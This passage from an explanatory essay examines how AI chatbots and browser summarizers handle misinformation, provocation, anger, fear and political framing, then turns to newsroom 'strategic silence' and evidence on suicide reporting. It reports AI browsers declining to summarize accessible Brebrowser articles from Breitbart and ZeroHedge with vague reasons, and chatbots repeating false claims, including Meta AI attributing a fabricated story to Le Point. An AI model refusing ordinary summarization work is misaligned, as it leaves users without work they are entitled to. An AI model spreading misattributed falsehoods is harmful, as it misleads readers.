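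The rate of repeating falsehoods doubled partly because chatbots refused less often. They declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025. NewsGuard counts responses that neither refused nor repeated the false claim as debunks, and these also rose, from 51% to 65% of prompts. Among prompts that received an answer, the rate of repeating falsehoods rose from about 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that answering more prompts and searching the web made chatbots more useful for some questions but also led them to spread more misinformation. Mistral's rate, however, was 37% in both years, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025).

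The rate also changes a lot from one round to the next. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports 20% for July 2025, a month before the 35%. The chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in a month. Each round covers about ten claims, so a few difficult ones can shift the average. In January 2026, the rate was just over 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That is lower than in August, but the difference is well within the usual variation between rounds.

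The American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a gentler test in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. In one leading question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, included an accurate analysis of it and reached the right conclusion.

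NPR also checked ordinary search results. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. That standard is generous, because a user might never open the one good link. Even so, the chatbots left the claims unchallenged less often than the search pages did. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, although Google's summaries debunked most of the claims and Microsoft Bing's did not. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses included useful context and links.

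Reliable reporting doesn't always correct AI answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) received misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the false claims. But a working paper that NPR describes found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones plentiful, which fits the earlier evidence on data voids.

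Some answers in NPR's test gave both the source of a claim and the reason to doubt it. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Much as in the third sentence about Ortiz, the reader learns who made the claim and why to be careful with it.

Meta AI did much worse with a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, so anyone who read only the first paragraph would have seen the false claim attributed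 to a respected magazine without that caveat.

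## Do AI summaries reward provocation?

AI summaries usually tone down provocative news, especially its anger. But a provocateur can still benefit if the system picks their story or gives them most of the summary. There is less evidence on selection than on tone, and no study seems to have directly measured how much space summaries give to provocative speakers.

### Does provocation get a story chosen?

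The closest evidence on selection comes from social media posts, not news articles. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash batches of 100 posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. The models saw only the first 200 characters of each post's text. They made 5,400 top-ten selections; the study's headline figure of 540,000 counts every post shown to a model.

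The researchers tried six instructions for choosing posts and used separate software to score each post for polarization, from 0 to 1. When the instruction was "Rank these posts", the chosen posts scored 0.21 higher on average than the whole pool, nearly as large a gap as when the researchers asked for posts that would generate debate (0.23). Asking for informative posts still produced a gap of 0.15.

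The models' treatment of toxic language depended much more on the instruction. When asked for posts that would get the most likes, shares and comments, Claude chose posts with roughly double the pool's average toxicity score (0.14 above an average of about 0.13). When asked for informative posts, it chose ones that scored 0.10 below average. Gemini behaved similarly, and GPT-4o Mini's choices changed less. A developer who asks for "engaging" stories may therefore get ruder ones without intending to.

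Part of the preference for polarizing posts may be a preference for news. The models favored posts about news and social issues over posts about daily life, and a post about a strike will probably score as more polarizing than one about breakfast. The preference for polarization was about twice as strong on Twitter/X, where 45% of posts were about news and social issues, as on Bluesky and Reddit, where around 80% were. Posts on those two sites also scored so high already that there was less room for the selected posts to score higher. The effect could be smaller in a news feed, where every candidate is already news.

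In a follow-up, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested models on 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter/X users who had described themselves in a survey. The models favored longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. Left-leaning users were overrepresented by 3.8 percentage points and right-leaning users by 2.6, while centrists were underrepresented by 4.9. But after the researchers adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the right-leaning advantage was no longer statistically significant for any model. The models seem to have picked right-leaning users mainly for what they wrote about and how they wrote it.

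The follow-up also shows how a model can give more attention to posts that have already received it. When the models were given like and repost counts, the posts they chose had an average of 7.8 likes, up from 2.8 when they were given only the text. The average follower count of the accounts behind those posts doubled to about 116,000, although a few very large accounts raise that average. If negative wording attracts clicks, a feed that uses such signals can reward it a second time, even if the wording itself doesn't make the model more likely to choose a post.

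A news article's outlet may matter more than its tone. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, models chose between articles largely by outlet, so an angry column in an established newspaper might be chosen over a calm report from an unknown site.

Xia and colleagues planned to include two provocative outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, in their browser audit, but the browsers consistently declined to summarize those sites, although the articles were accessible. Comet, for example, cited the user's or organization's settings. The researchers don't establish the real reason, which could be a safety policy, a technical block or something the publishers did. The audit therefore leaves out two outlets whose articles might have been the hardest test of how the browsers handle tone.

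### Anger fades more than fear

The browser audit provides the best evidence on tone. It covers 13,777 political articles that 15 American outlets published between January 2024 and June 2025. In February and March 2026, the researchers had Chrome, Edge and Comet summarize each article with their default features, producing 41,331 summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then labeled anger and fear in every article and summary as absent, moderate or strong.

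On average, 56.1% of angry articles received a less angry summary, and only 2.3% of calm articles received an angry one. Summaries reduced fear for 21.2% of fearful articles and introduced it for 11.7% of articles that had none. A reduction could mean that the emotion disappeared or that it went from strong to moderate.

| | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any anger | 59.5% | 20.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
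| Strong anger | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Any fear | 77.6% | 65.3% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Strong fear | 13.7% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 11.0% |
| Angry articles with a less angry summary | | 73% | 53% | 42% |
| Fearful articles with a less fearful summary | | 27% | 20% | 17% |
| Fearless articles with a fearful summary | | 6% | 15% | 14% |

Strong anger appeared in 791 articles but in only 37 of Edge's summaries, 118 of Chrome's and 249 of Comet's. Fear persisted much more, and most of each browser's summaries still expressed some.

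The two rates for fear understate how much more often summaries reduced fear than added it, because more than three times as many articles expressed fear as didn't. In an average browser, summaries reduced fear for about 2,270 articles and added it for about 360. They also reduced general negativity for 34.8% of negative articles and introduced it for 8.8% of the others.

To learn why some summaries are more frightening than their sources, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries did. The usual cause was compression. One MSNBC article devoted 20 paragraphs to whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend checks", payments promised from government savings, with quotes from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened with the statement that the checks were almost certainly not coming. A carefully balanced article about a Democratic primary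 became a story of "conflict" and "tension". In one case, only the order changed. The article began with firefighters bringing a blaze under control, but the summaries began with the fire breaking out.

These summaries made the news less ambiguous, which Galtung and Ruge expected to happen at every step between the event and the reader. A model can do this without inventing anything. If an article gives a warning and three reasons not to worry, a one-sentence summary will probably keep the warning and drop the reasons.

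The finding on anger is strong because the change is large, but some of that change may reflect length. A long article has more room for angry quotations than a summary does. The audit includes no human-written summaries for comparison, and an editor's summary of the same article might also have been much calmer.

The fear figures are less certain. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on 74% of the fear labels in a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. Random labeling errors alone would make some summaries look more fearful than their sources and others less. For anger, agreement was 80%, and errors at that rate couldn't plausibly produce a split as uneven as 56.1% to 2.3%.

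Summaries also lost much of what makes provocative writing engaging. Of the 2,305 articles that software rated as highly engaging, 78.0% received less engaging summaries. So someone who holds an audience with an outrageous style loses some of that advantage in a browser summary.

### Praise softens more easily than criticism

The browsers softened some political content more than others. This table shows how often the summary of an article that favored or criticized a party was more neutral than the article itself.

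| Articles that | Number | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor Republicans | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Criticize Republicans | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Favor Democrats | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Criticize Democrats | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

Across the three browsers, summaries neutralized 41.2% of pro-Republican articles but only 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. The rates for pro-Democratic and anti-Democratic articles were almost the same, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

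Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries to find out why. They noticed that articles usually favored a party through upbeat wording, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summarizer can easily drop. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so removing it would have left little to summarize.

That would explain the Republican figures but not the Democratic ones. The researchers' explanation is that anti-Republican articles tended to be entirely about what Republicans had done wrong, while criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans. The labels give this some support, since 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

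This explanation is plausible, but it can't explain Edge's summaries, because all three browsers summarized the same articles and Edge neutralized pro-Republican ones far more often than Comet did. In one case, Comet reported that an article argued it was misleading to blame Trump, while Edge reported that the article discussed whether he was responsible. Edge usually introduced its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased towards softening pro-Republican content.

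In an earlier study, *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) also found a lean towards the Democrats when several models summarized 20,344 articles on five divisive issues. The lean was strongest on gun control. In the browser audit, however, gun stories were among those whose summaries moved furthest to the right. Only 162 of the audit's articles were about guns, and the two studies used different models and measures, so the direction of bias on a single issue may not be stable.

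If the explanation about criticism is right, a summarizer can drop an attack that is incidental to an article but will probably keep some form of one that is the article's main subject. Six of the ten articles about the council meeting are about Hale's insult, and a summarizer that reads only those six can soften "parasite" but has little else to report.

### A hundred AI relays

News may pass through several AI systems before it reaches a reader, for example when one system condenses an article and another builds a digest from the result. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested an extreme version of this. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 relays. At the end, the model rewrote the message for a human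 reader. They ran each chain 100 times.

One text was an invented news story about a city that plans to renovate three libraries after a six-to-three council vote. The story shrank from 195 words to about 50, and only 34% of the 26 details the researchers tracked survived. The city's name always survived, the council's survived half the time, and the names of the three people in the story survived between 25% and 50% of the time. Most quotations and hedges disappeared, and half were gone within one to three relays.

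In the original story about libraries, Councilman Robert Tran votes against the plan and warns of cost overruns. He lost the most attention of anyone in the story. When the researchers gave people the final version, only 1% could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan, although 78% knew how much the project would cost. This is a counterexample to the idea that AI always favors conflict. But Tran's objection was polite and took up only one paragraph, so we can't tell whether an insult would have disappeared too.

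In another experiment, the researchers relayed texts with four arguments each, about either new apartment buildings or a controversial speaker at a university. Two arguments in each text were "strong", meaning that they come to mind easily and persuade people, and two were "weak". After 100 relays, the strong arguments retained an average of 25% of their key points, compared with 14% for the weak ones. When the researchers relayed each argument separately, the gap was small for housing and slightly reversed for the speaker. So the weak arguments lost more key points mainly because they were competing for space. Arguments for and against each proposal survived equally well overall.

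Strong arguments aren't necessarily provocative. In the text about hosting the speaker, one strong argument was that the visit could lead to violence, and one weak argument was that students learn from challenging views. Readers of the relayed version rated safety as more important than readers of the original did (4.43 against 4.00 on a five-point scale), but their support for hosting the speaker was about the same. This fits the browser audit, where fear was harder to remove than anger.

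To study emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara used posts about changing jobs. The emotional intensity of the most excited post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale, while that of a moderately emotional one fell only from 4.02 to 3.17. In a separate test, they relayed posts that expressed particular emotions. After 100 relays, another model still recognized anger in 94% of the chains that began with an angry post, but in only 59% once Gemini had rewritten the post for a human. Most of the rest had become hopeful.

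The 94% figure doesn't measure how strong the anger remained. The judging model had to choose the best description from anger, anxiety, disgust, joy and hope, so even a faintly irritated post would count as angry. The hopeful rewriting may also be peculiar to personal posts, since a model that is encouraging about somebody's new job may not be encouraging about a war.

These experiments used one model and a handful of texts. Real news rarely goes through anything like 100 relays, so the most relevant results are the changes that happened almost immediately, such as the loss of quotations and hedges.

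### Can a calm summary still favor bad news?

An older experiment seems to point the other way. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave a January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories that psychologists had used to study how people retell things. The model shortened each story, then shortened its own summary, for three steps in all. The researchers repeated this five times per story and counted which details survived.

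ChatGPT kept more negative details than positive ones, by about 12 percentage points. In a story about a flight to Australia, for example, it was more likely to keep the passenger with a nasty cold than the free upgrade to business class. It also tended to turn ambiguous details into negative ones. In the original story, a man is "taking an old woman's bag", which could mean helping her or stealing from her, and the summaries usually described it as stealing.

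Threats had a much larger advantage. Given a list of statements about a running shoe, ChatGPT kept the warning that its straps could cause sprained ankles and dropped less threatening complaints, such as that the shoe would smell if it wasn't cleaned. It also favored information about relationships over other details, and gossip most of all. People in the original experiments had similar preferences, except that they kept gossip and ordinary social information equally well.

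These results differ from the newer ones mainly because the studies measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events remained in the text, while the browser audit measured how emotional the text sounded. A summary that keeps "Three people died in the fire" and drops the reopening of a school favors bad news, even though the sentence it keeps contains no anger and little emotional language. A summarizer can therefore make the news sound calmer while keeping a larger share of the bad news than the good.

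The 2023 model is also almost four years old, and developers have since done a lot to change how models write. The stories in the experiment were mostly fictional, with good and bad details of similar importance, while the worst event in a news report is often the reason it was written. The difference in the number of steps probably matters less, because most of the change in the experiment happened in the first summary.

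The 2023 result is a good reason to suspect that AI summaries prefer threats, but it is weak evidence about today's products. To settle the question, somebody would have to count how many threatening, negative and neutral claims current models keep from real news articles. PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023) includes a comparison from an interview about the study. A climber who asks for daily advice wants a storm forecast to stand out, but someone who asks for a news summary doesn't want the threats exaggerated.

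### Calmer than the article, more framed than a human summary

A summary can also influence readers through framing without sounding angry. Pastorino and Moosavi built a benchmark called FIFO to measure how often this happens (*Frame In, Frame Out*, 2025). It contains 15,499 summaries that 27 models wrote of BBC articles, with one-sentence summaries by human writers for comparison. In one example, the human writer reported a study's finding that burgers and sausages on sale in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat. A model's summary described a country "hit by a growing scandal" over meat.

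Human writers framed about 53% of their summaries of political news, more than for any other topic. Nearly all the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, framed political news even more often. But within the same family of models, the larger versions framed slightly less than the smaller ones, so training may matter more than size.

The percentages come from an unusual calculation. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and human experts checked 320 of the results. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had labeled as framed, and in 16.3% of those they had labeled as not framed. Pastorino and Moosavi then gave every summary one of those two values and averaged them. If *p* is the share that the models labeled as framed, the reported rate is

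16.3% + 61.5% × *p*

Every rate must therefore fall between 16.3% and 77.8%. The human baseline of 53% means that the voting models labeled about 60% of the human-written summaries as framed. If they labeled every political summary a system wrote as framed, its rate would be 77.8%, only about 25 points above that baseline.

This correction is reasonable if the voting models make the same mistakes on every kind of text. But all 320 checked summaries were written by AI, and the researchers applied the same correction to the human-written ones. If the voting models are worse at spotting framing in human writing, the comparison between AI and human summaries could be wrong. Framed texts also tended to be longer, though the correlation was weak.

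FIFO doesn't contradict the browser audit. The audit compared AI summaries with the full articles, while FIFO compared them with one-sentence summaries written by professionals. "Growing scandal" may be milder than the angriest quotation in an article and still more dramatic than what a BBC editor would write. FIFO also tested old models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of the rate in current products.

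### How much space does the insult get?

None of these studies measures how much of a summary goes to people who behave provocatively. Cunningham and colleagues come closest, because they estimated how much of each parliamentary speech reached the summary, but they didn't rate the speeches for provocation. Adding provocation ratings to their data would be a good start. The evidence that summaries overrepresent partisan material doesn't show whether they favor provocation, because it depends on unreliable labels and partisan speakers may be polite.

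Researchers could get a clearer answer by writing pairs of articles that are identical except that Hale insults Ortiz in one and politely disagrees in the other. If Hale got more sentences in the summaries of the versions with the insult, the summarizer would be rewarding the insult.

Even a summarizer with no such preference can give provocation a lot of space. The earlier summary of the council meeting gave three of its five sentences to the insult, in proportion to the six articles out of ten. Here is the same summary without the anger:

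> Councillor Hale criticized Councillor Ortiz at Tuesday's council meeting. Ortiz objected to the remark. Hale stood by it. The council passed next year's budget by seven votes to four. Library hours will fall, which one councillor said would hurt poorer districts.

The polite version still gives the quarrel 60% of the sentences, puts it first and names both participants. The quarrel's share of the words rises from 42.5% to 44% because the polite wording is one word longer. An audit of tone would nevertheless show a clear improvement.

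Now compare a summary that keeps the insult but puts the budget first:

> The council passed next year's budget by seven votes to four. Library hours will fall, which Councillor Moss said would hurt poorer districts. The city treasurer, Lind, said the cuts would close a deficit. During the vote, Councillor Hale called Councillor Ortiz "a parasite".

| Version | Angry wording | Quarrel's share of sentences | Share compared with the coverage |
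|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Yes | 60% | 1.0 |
| Softened summary | No | 60% | 1.0 |
| Budget first | Yes | 25% | 0.42 |

The softened version sounds best, but the last one gives Hale the least attention. Muting the tone and reducing the attention are separate changes, and the browser audit measured only tone. Its 56.1% figure doesn't show whether the summaries gave provocateurs more space than the articles did, less, or the same amount.

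The 60% comes from the newsrooms, and a summarizer would have to give much more weight to policy to undo it. In the coverage, the odds that an article is about the insult rather than the budget are three to two. In the budget-first summary, the odds for a sentence are one to three, so the summarizer has to weight the budget against the insult 4.5 times as heavily as the coverage does. A summarizer that only reflects its sources will reproduce the press's priorities, including whatever rewards the press gives to provocation.

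The browser audit offers weak evidence that summaries also reflect an outlet's politics. For neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% of the summaries leaned right and 1% leaned left. For neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% leaned left and almost none leaned right. The browsers may have reacted to the outlet's name, or to a slant in the articles that was too slight to show up in their labels.

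### Can softer wording make an extreme claim look moderate?

Removing anger from a statement can also remove information. Suppose Hale tells the meeting, "Lock up the parasites who sleep in our library!" A summarizer could calm this down in two ways:

- Hale proposed jailing people who sleep in the library.
- Hale called for firmer rules on sleeping in the library.

Both sentences are free of anger, but readers learn what Hale wants only from the one about jail. The one about firmer rules makes an extreme proposal sound like something most residents might support. An accuracy check could miss this, because jailing people is a firmer rule. The summary would then help Hale more than a direct quotation would.

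The softened account of the insult has a similar problem. "Criticized" could refer to a fair point about the budget, so readers can't tell that Hale behaved badly or why Ortiz objected. Xia and colleagues point out that, in journalism generally, emotional and evaluative language can convey how important or urgent an event is.

The audit has no count of how often extreme claims become moderate ones. Edge tended to turn an argument about Trump into a discussion of whether he was responsible, which shows that the wording can shift this way. But this was an article's argument rather than a politician's threat, and the researchers read only 15 sets of summaries to examine Edge's behavior.

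The relay experiments provide some evidence about how readers react. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely cautious to absurdly certain ("mathematical fact"). After 100 relays, all ten had moved towards the same moderately confident tone. People rated an overconfident text as more credible after it was relayed than in its original form (4.31 against 3.42 on a seven-point scale), and trusted it more.

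This supports the worry that a smoother version of an overblown claim can be more convincing. But a cautious text also gained credibility, so readers may just have liked the model's style. The smoother wording of the overconfident text also didn't make people more willing to use sweeteners. And a claim about diet drinks is very different from a threat to jail people, and readers who already know a politician may not be so easily reassured.

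The same study offers little support for the idea that calmer wording weakens a provocation by making people less likely to share it. Readers found the relayed version of a very emotional post about changing jobs less genuine and less memorable, but they were just as willing to share it. They were more willing to share a mildly emotional post after the relays than before. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with a politician's insult, so we don't know whether people would share a polite summary of Hale's outburst less than the original.

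## Should a summarizer leave provocative claims out?

A polite summary of Hale's outburst still tells readers about it. A summarizer could instead leave it out. When editors do this for the public good, Joan Donovan and danah boyd call it strategic silence in *Stop the Presses?* (2019). They were writing about newsrooms and social media platforms, not AI summarizers, so some parts of their argument apply here better than others.

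### The case for silence

One of the two main cases is white supremacist violence. In the 1920s, the Ku Klux Klan grew to millions of members. Its leaders boasted that the press had "more than any other agency, increased the membership", according to the historian Felix Harcourt in *The Black Press and the Ku Klux Klan*, an article for the African American Intellectual History Society. Many white-owned papers covered the Klan's parades and initiations neutrally, because the stories sold and taking a side could drive readers away.

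Hostile coverage may have helped the Klan too. Bunk's *The Media and the Ku Klux Klan* mentions an estimate that one newspaper's exposé helped the Klan gain hundreds of thousands of members. But Klan leaders had reason to exaggerate their publicity, and nobody knows how fast the movement would have grown without the coverage.

The other case is suicide. Journalists in many countries have guidelines against describing the method, sensationalizing the death or making it the top story. Editors who follow them still report the death but leave out details that might lead someone to copy it.

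*Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism* (boyd, 2018), a talk to journalists, describes a more recent problem. Manipulators stage a spectacle on social media to attract reporters. They attach an unfamiliar phrase to it, so that people who look it up land in a data void that the manipulators have filled. Finally, they provoke a platform into banning them and present themselves as martyrs.

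Conspiracy theorists followed this pattern with the phrase "crisis actors", which they used to claim that witnesses to mass shootings were performers. According to boyd, even a report denying the claim would serve their purpose, because people who distrust the media would look up the phrase for themselves.

Ignoring a stunt doesn't always end it. In 2010, Terry Jones, a Florida pastor whose church had no more than fifty members, threatened to burn a Quran. Most major outlets ignored him at first, but coverage by bloggers and smaller sites pressured them to follow. Jones called off the burning and the coverage faded, but in March 2011 he burned a Quran. At least 12 people died in the protests that followed in Afghanistan. Although boyd blames the press for amplifying the threat, the sequence also suggests that someone who loses attention may do something worse to get it back.

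Phillips (2018), in *The Oxygen of Amplification*, interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media about this dilemma. They feared that covering extremists would make them more visible, normalize their views and encourage imitators. Many were just as worried that ignoring extremists would let their ideas spread unchallenged, or leave the story to a reporter who understood it less well. Phillips proposed three tests:

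- Has the story spread beyond the group where it started?
- Would reporting it benefit the public, for example by opening a new conversation?
- Could it cause harm, such as by exposing a victim again or giving someone a crime to copy?

Campaigns about mass killers ask news organizations to leave out much less. Lankford and Madfis, in *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else*, argue that many mass shooters want fame and that some contact news organizations to get it. They would withhold the killer's name and face but report the rest, since details of the killer's behavior can help people recognize warning signs. The parents of a victim of the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, founded a similar campaign called No Notoriety. According to Pacific Standard's *Does Naming the Shooter in the Media Lead to More Mass Violence?*, a US federal commission endorsed it in 2018.

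### Does restraint work?

The best evidence comes from suicide reporting. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues combined the 20 most reliable studies they could find. Each compared suicides before and after media reports, over at most two months.

| Type of coverage | Change in suicides | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
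|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | +13% | +8% to +18% | 14 |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method reported | +30% by that method | +18% to +44% | 11 |
| Each additional report on suicide in general | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% | 5 |

Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published. The 13% also isn't the share of deaths that careful reporting would prevent, because a celebrity's death may affect vulnerable people however the press covers it. The larger figure for a reported method is more useful here because it suggests that a specific detail matters. Studies of general reporting found no clear effect, but they typically followed up for only a day. The results support leaving out certain details much more strongly than ignoring the subject.

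It is harder to show that guidelines save lives. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, the share of stories that didn't describe the method rose by about a third. Reporting also clearly improved on two others of the 13 recommendations examined: educating the public, and not reducing a suicide to a single cause. It did not improve on the recommendation closest to salience, which asks editors not to make suicide the top story or repeat it unduly.

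Only three of the studies measured deaths. Their combined estimate was a 3% fall, but the confidence interval ran from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The largest reduction was in Austria, particularly in regions where the press had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Canada's guidelines, which some journalists opposed, were less successful.

The most dramatic example comes from Vienna, where prevention experts asked newspapers in mid-1987 to stop or minimize their coverage of subway suicides after a rise in cases. According to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, suicides and attempts on the subway fell from 19 in the first half of the year to 3 in the second, and stayed low for years. Some fall was likely after such a peak, but chance is unlikely to explain one that lasted. The experts believed coverage had improved, but they didn't base this on a systematic count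 of articles, so the link between coverage and the fall is less certain than the fall itself.

A more recent German study, *News for life* (Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr, 2023), measured both coverage and deaths. The researchers offered online training to 63 newsrooms in 2019, of which 22 took part, and then examined 4,015 articles. Stories that included the method or location of a suicide fell by about half immediately after each of two rounds of training. But newsrooms that had declined the training improved about as much as those that took it, so something else may have caused the drop.

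The researchers also reported that the trained newsrooms had fewer days with a burst of such stories. Those newsrooms accounted for 4 of the 13 bursts before the training and 4 of the 19 after it. The published p-value of 0.019 comes from a test meant for paired observations, which these weren't. An ordinary comparison of the two proportions gives about 0.7, so chance could easily explain the difference. The estimate that the training prevented 17 suicides is just as tentative, as Arendt and colleagues acknowledge.

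Evidence about mass shootings is more limited. An earlier version of *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* examined shooting coverage on ABC's evening news from January 2013 to June 2016. A simple correlation could mislead, since more shootings also produce more coverage. The study therefore used deaths in disasters around the world, which reduce coverage of shootings for reasons unrelated to the shootings themselves. It found that more coverage led to more mass shootings over the following 4 to 10 days. This finding assumes that disasters affect shootings only by reducing coverage of them.

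The study tested the effect of the amount of coverage, not of naming the killer. In the final version, Jetter and Walker (2022) found more mass shootings after anniversaries of the deadliest past attacks, and interpreted their results as contagion rather than fame-seeking. If they are right, leaving out the name may achieve less than its supporters hope, because the attack would still be prominent in the news.

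There seems to be no comparable evidence on political insults or slogans. Suicide researchers can count deaths in official records, but it isn't clear what to count after a newspaper ignores a politician's insult. The suicide findings make it plausible that restraint can help elsewhere, but they can't show that leaving out Hale's "parasite" would improve anyone's behavior or judgment.

### What silence can cost

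Press silence works only if most outlets join in. A September 2018 column reproduced by The Verge Today argues that avoiding a word such as "incel" would take a degree of cooperation, or even collusion, that American media have rarely shown. "Incel" is short for "involuntary celibate", a label used in misogynistic online forums. Phillips describes the opposite pressure on reporters, who are expected to cover whatever other reporters are covering. In an op-ed excerpted by Hot Air (2018), Donovan and boyd acknowledge that competition for readers has eroded an older habit of restraint.

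boyd's reply is that a large outlet's decision matters even when smaller ones have already published, because it brings the story to far more people. That's true, but it doesn't change the incentives. An editor who holds back pays the whole cost in lost readers, while the benefit is spread across society and disappears if a rival runs the story. Suicide guidelines may be easier to follow because they still let a newspaper publish its story.

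A more serious risk is that silence will hide a real threat. When the Klan rose in Portland, Oregon, the *Portland Telegram* opposed it and lost its new building under the Klan's attacks. The Skanner quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson as saying that the city's three other dailies "broke their silence only after the Klan was declining". They may have stayed silent more out of fear than strategy, but either way their readers missed the information.

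The Black press argued at the time about whether to cover the Klan. Some editors favored what they called "dignified silence", Harcourt said in an interview with WNYC Studios. The *Messenger*, a Black socialist monthly, compared the Klan to a fire that would burn itself out if ignored, but not before people had died. Other papers showed that it was possible to inform readers about the threat without giving the Klan publicity. Some reported only its cancelled parades and infighting, and the *Savannah Tribune* concentrated on the NAACP's campaign against it.

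Phillips later saw a similar problem in coverage of Donald Trump. In *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification*, Phillips (2024) writes that some outlets had learned the lesson about amplification "a little too well" and stopped reporting many of Trump's most outrageous falsehoods. These still circulated among his supporters, but many other people no longer knew what a presidential candidate was saying. This is an experienced observer's impression, not a measurement, but it identifies an important exception to any rule against repeating provocative claims, because voters need to know about the extreme statements of people who may govern them.

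Leaving a claim out can also be paternalistic. When boyd suggested withholding some coverage, a newspaper publisher compared it to the Pentagon's requests not to print things and insisted on a duty to tell the public what it needed to hear. boyd answers that editors can't avoid choosing, since a front page has limited space, and that declining to amplify people doesn't stop them from speaking. This is a better reply to the charge of censorship than to the charge of paternalism. Omitting a story because readers might react badly, rather than because it is unimportant, requires evidence that the harm is likely. Such evidence exists for details of suicide methods but not for most political arguments.

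Losing coverage can also be useful to the people who lose it. In August 2018, several platforms banned a well-known conspiracy theorist. News organizations discussed the ban extensively, and thousands of people downloaded his app, although the ban also cost him significant revenue. boyd thinks such accusations of bias are often stunts and can't be settled with evidence, so giving in won't help. But Phillips points out that many conservatives sincerely feel that mainstream culture is trying to shut them out, and unexplained omissions are likely to reinforce that feeling. The browsers that refused to summarize Breitbart and ZeroHedge for Xia and colleagues gave little useful explanation, so a reader could easily suspect political bias.

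Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as provocation. boyd admits that newsworthiness is subjective but doesn't treat hate and intolerance as a legitimate "side" of a story. Most people would accept that for a Klan leaflet, but they would disagree about a blunt speech on immigration or religion. Two editors can usually apply "don't describe the method" in the same way, but they usually can't with "leave out provocation". If library users shout down the council to protest shorter hours, a rule against provocation could remove them along with Hale.

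### From silence to amplification

Donovan and boyd now argue for *strategic amplification*, meaning that news organizations and platforms should take responsibility for what they spread and how. boyd explains that when the two researchers used the term "strategic silence", journalists heard only "silence" and reacted with outrage, however much the researchers stressed "strategic". Thinking about amplification also gives editors an option besides reporting or not reporting, because they can report an event and still withhold the part that serves the manipulator.

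boyd's example is the 2018 attack in Toronto in which a man drove a van into pedestrians. Journalists clearly had to cover it. But in boyd's view they could have explained the attacker's hatred of women without the word "incel", which led readers who searched for it to the forums that promoted that hatred. Reporting on the talk, DeFeudis (2018), in *danah boyd to journalists*, describes a practical check: search for an unfamiliar term before printing it, and rephrase if the results are full of conspiracy theories.

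This approach meets several of the objections, since it doesn't hide the threat and an outlet can use it without waiting for its rivals. It still depends on boyd's claim that denials send people searching. According to the Verge column, some recent research found that the "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens a false belief, is overstated. That weakens the case for avoiding corrections but doesn't settle the matter, because a denial might persuade most readers and still send a small, receptive group to the manipulators' pages.

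The way a story is told can do some good, and leaving the story out would lose that benefit. Researchers at MedUni Vienna found that suicide rates fell in the week after reports about people who had coped with a crisis, most clearly where many people read those reports.

### When the reader has asked

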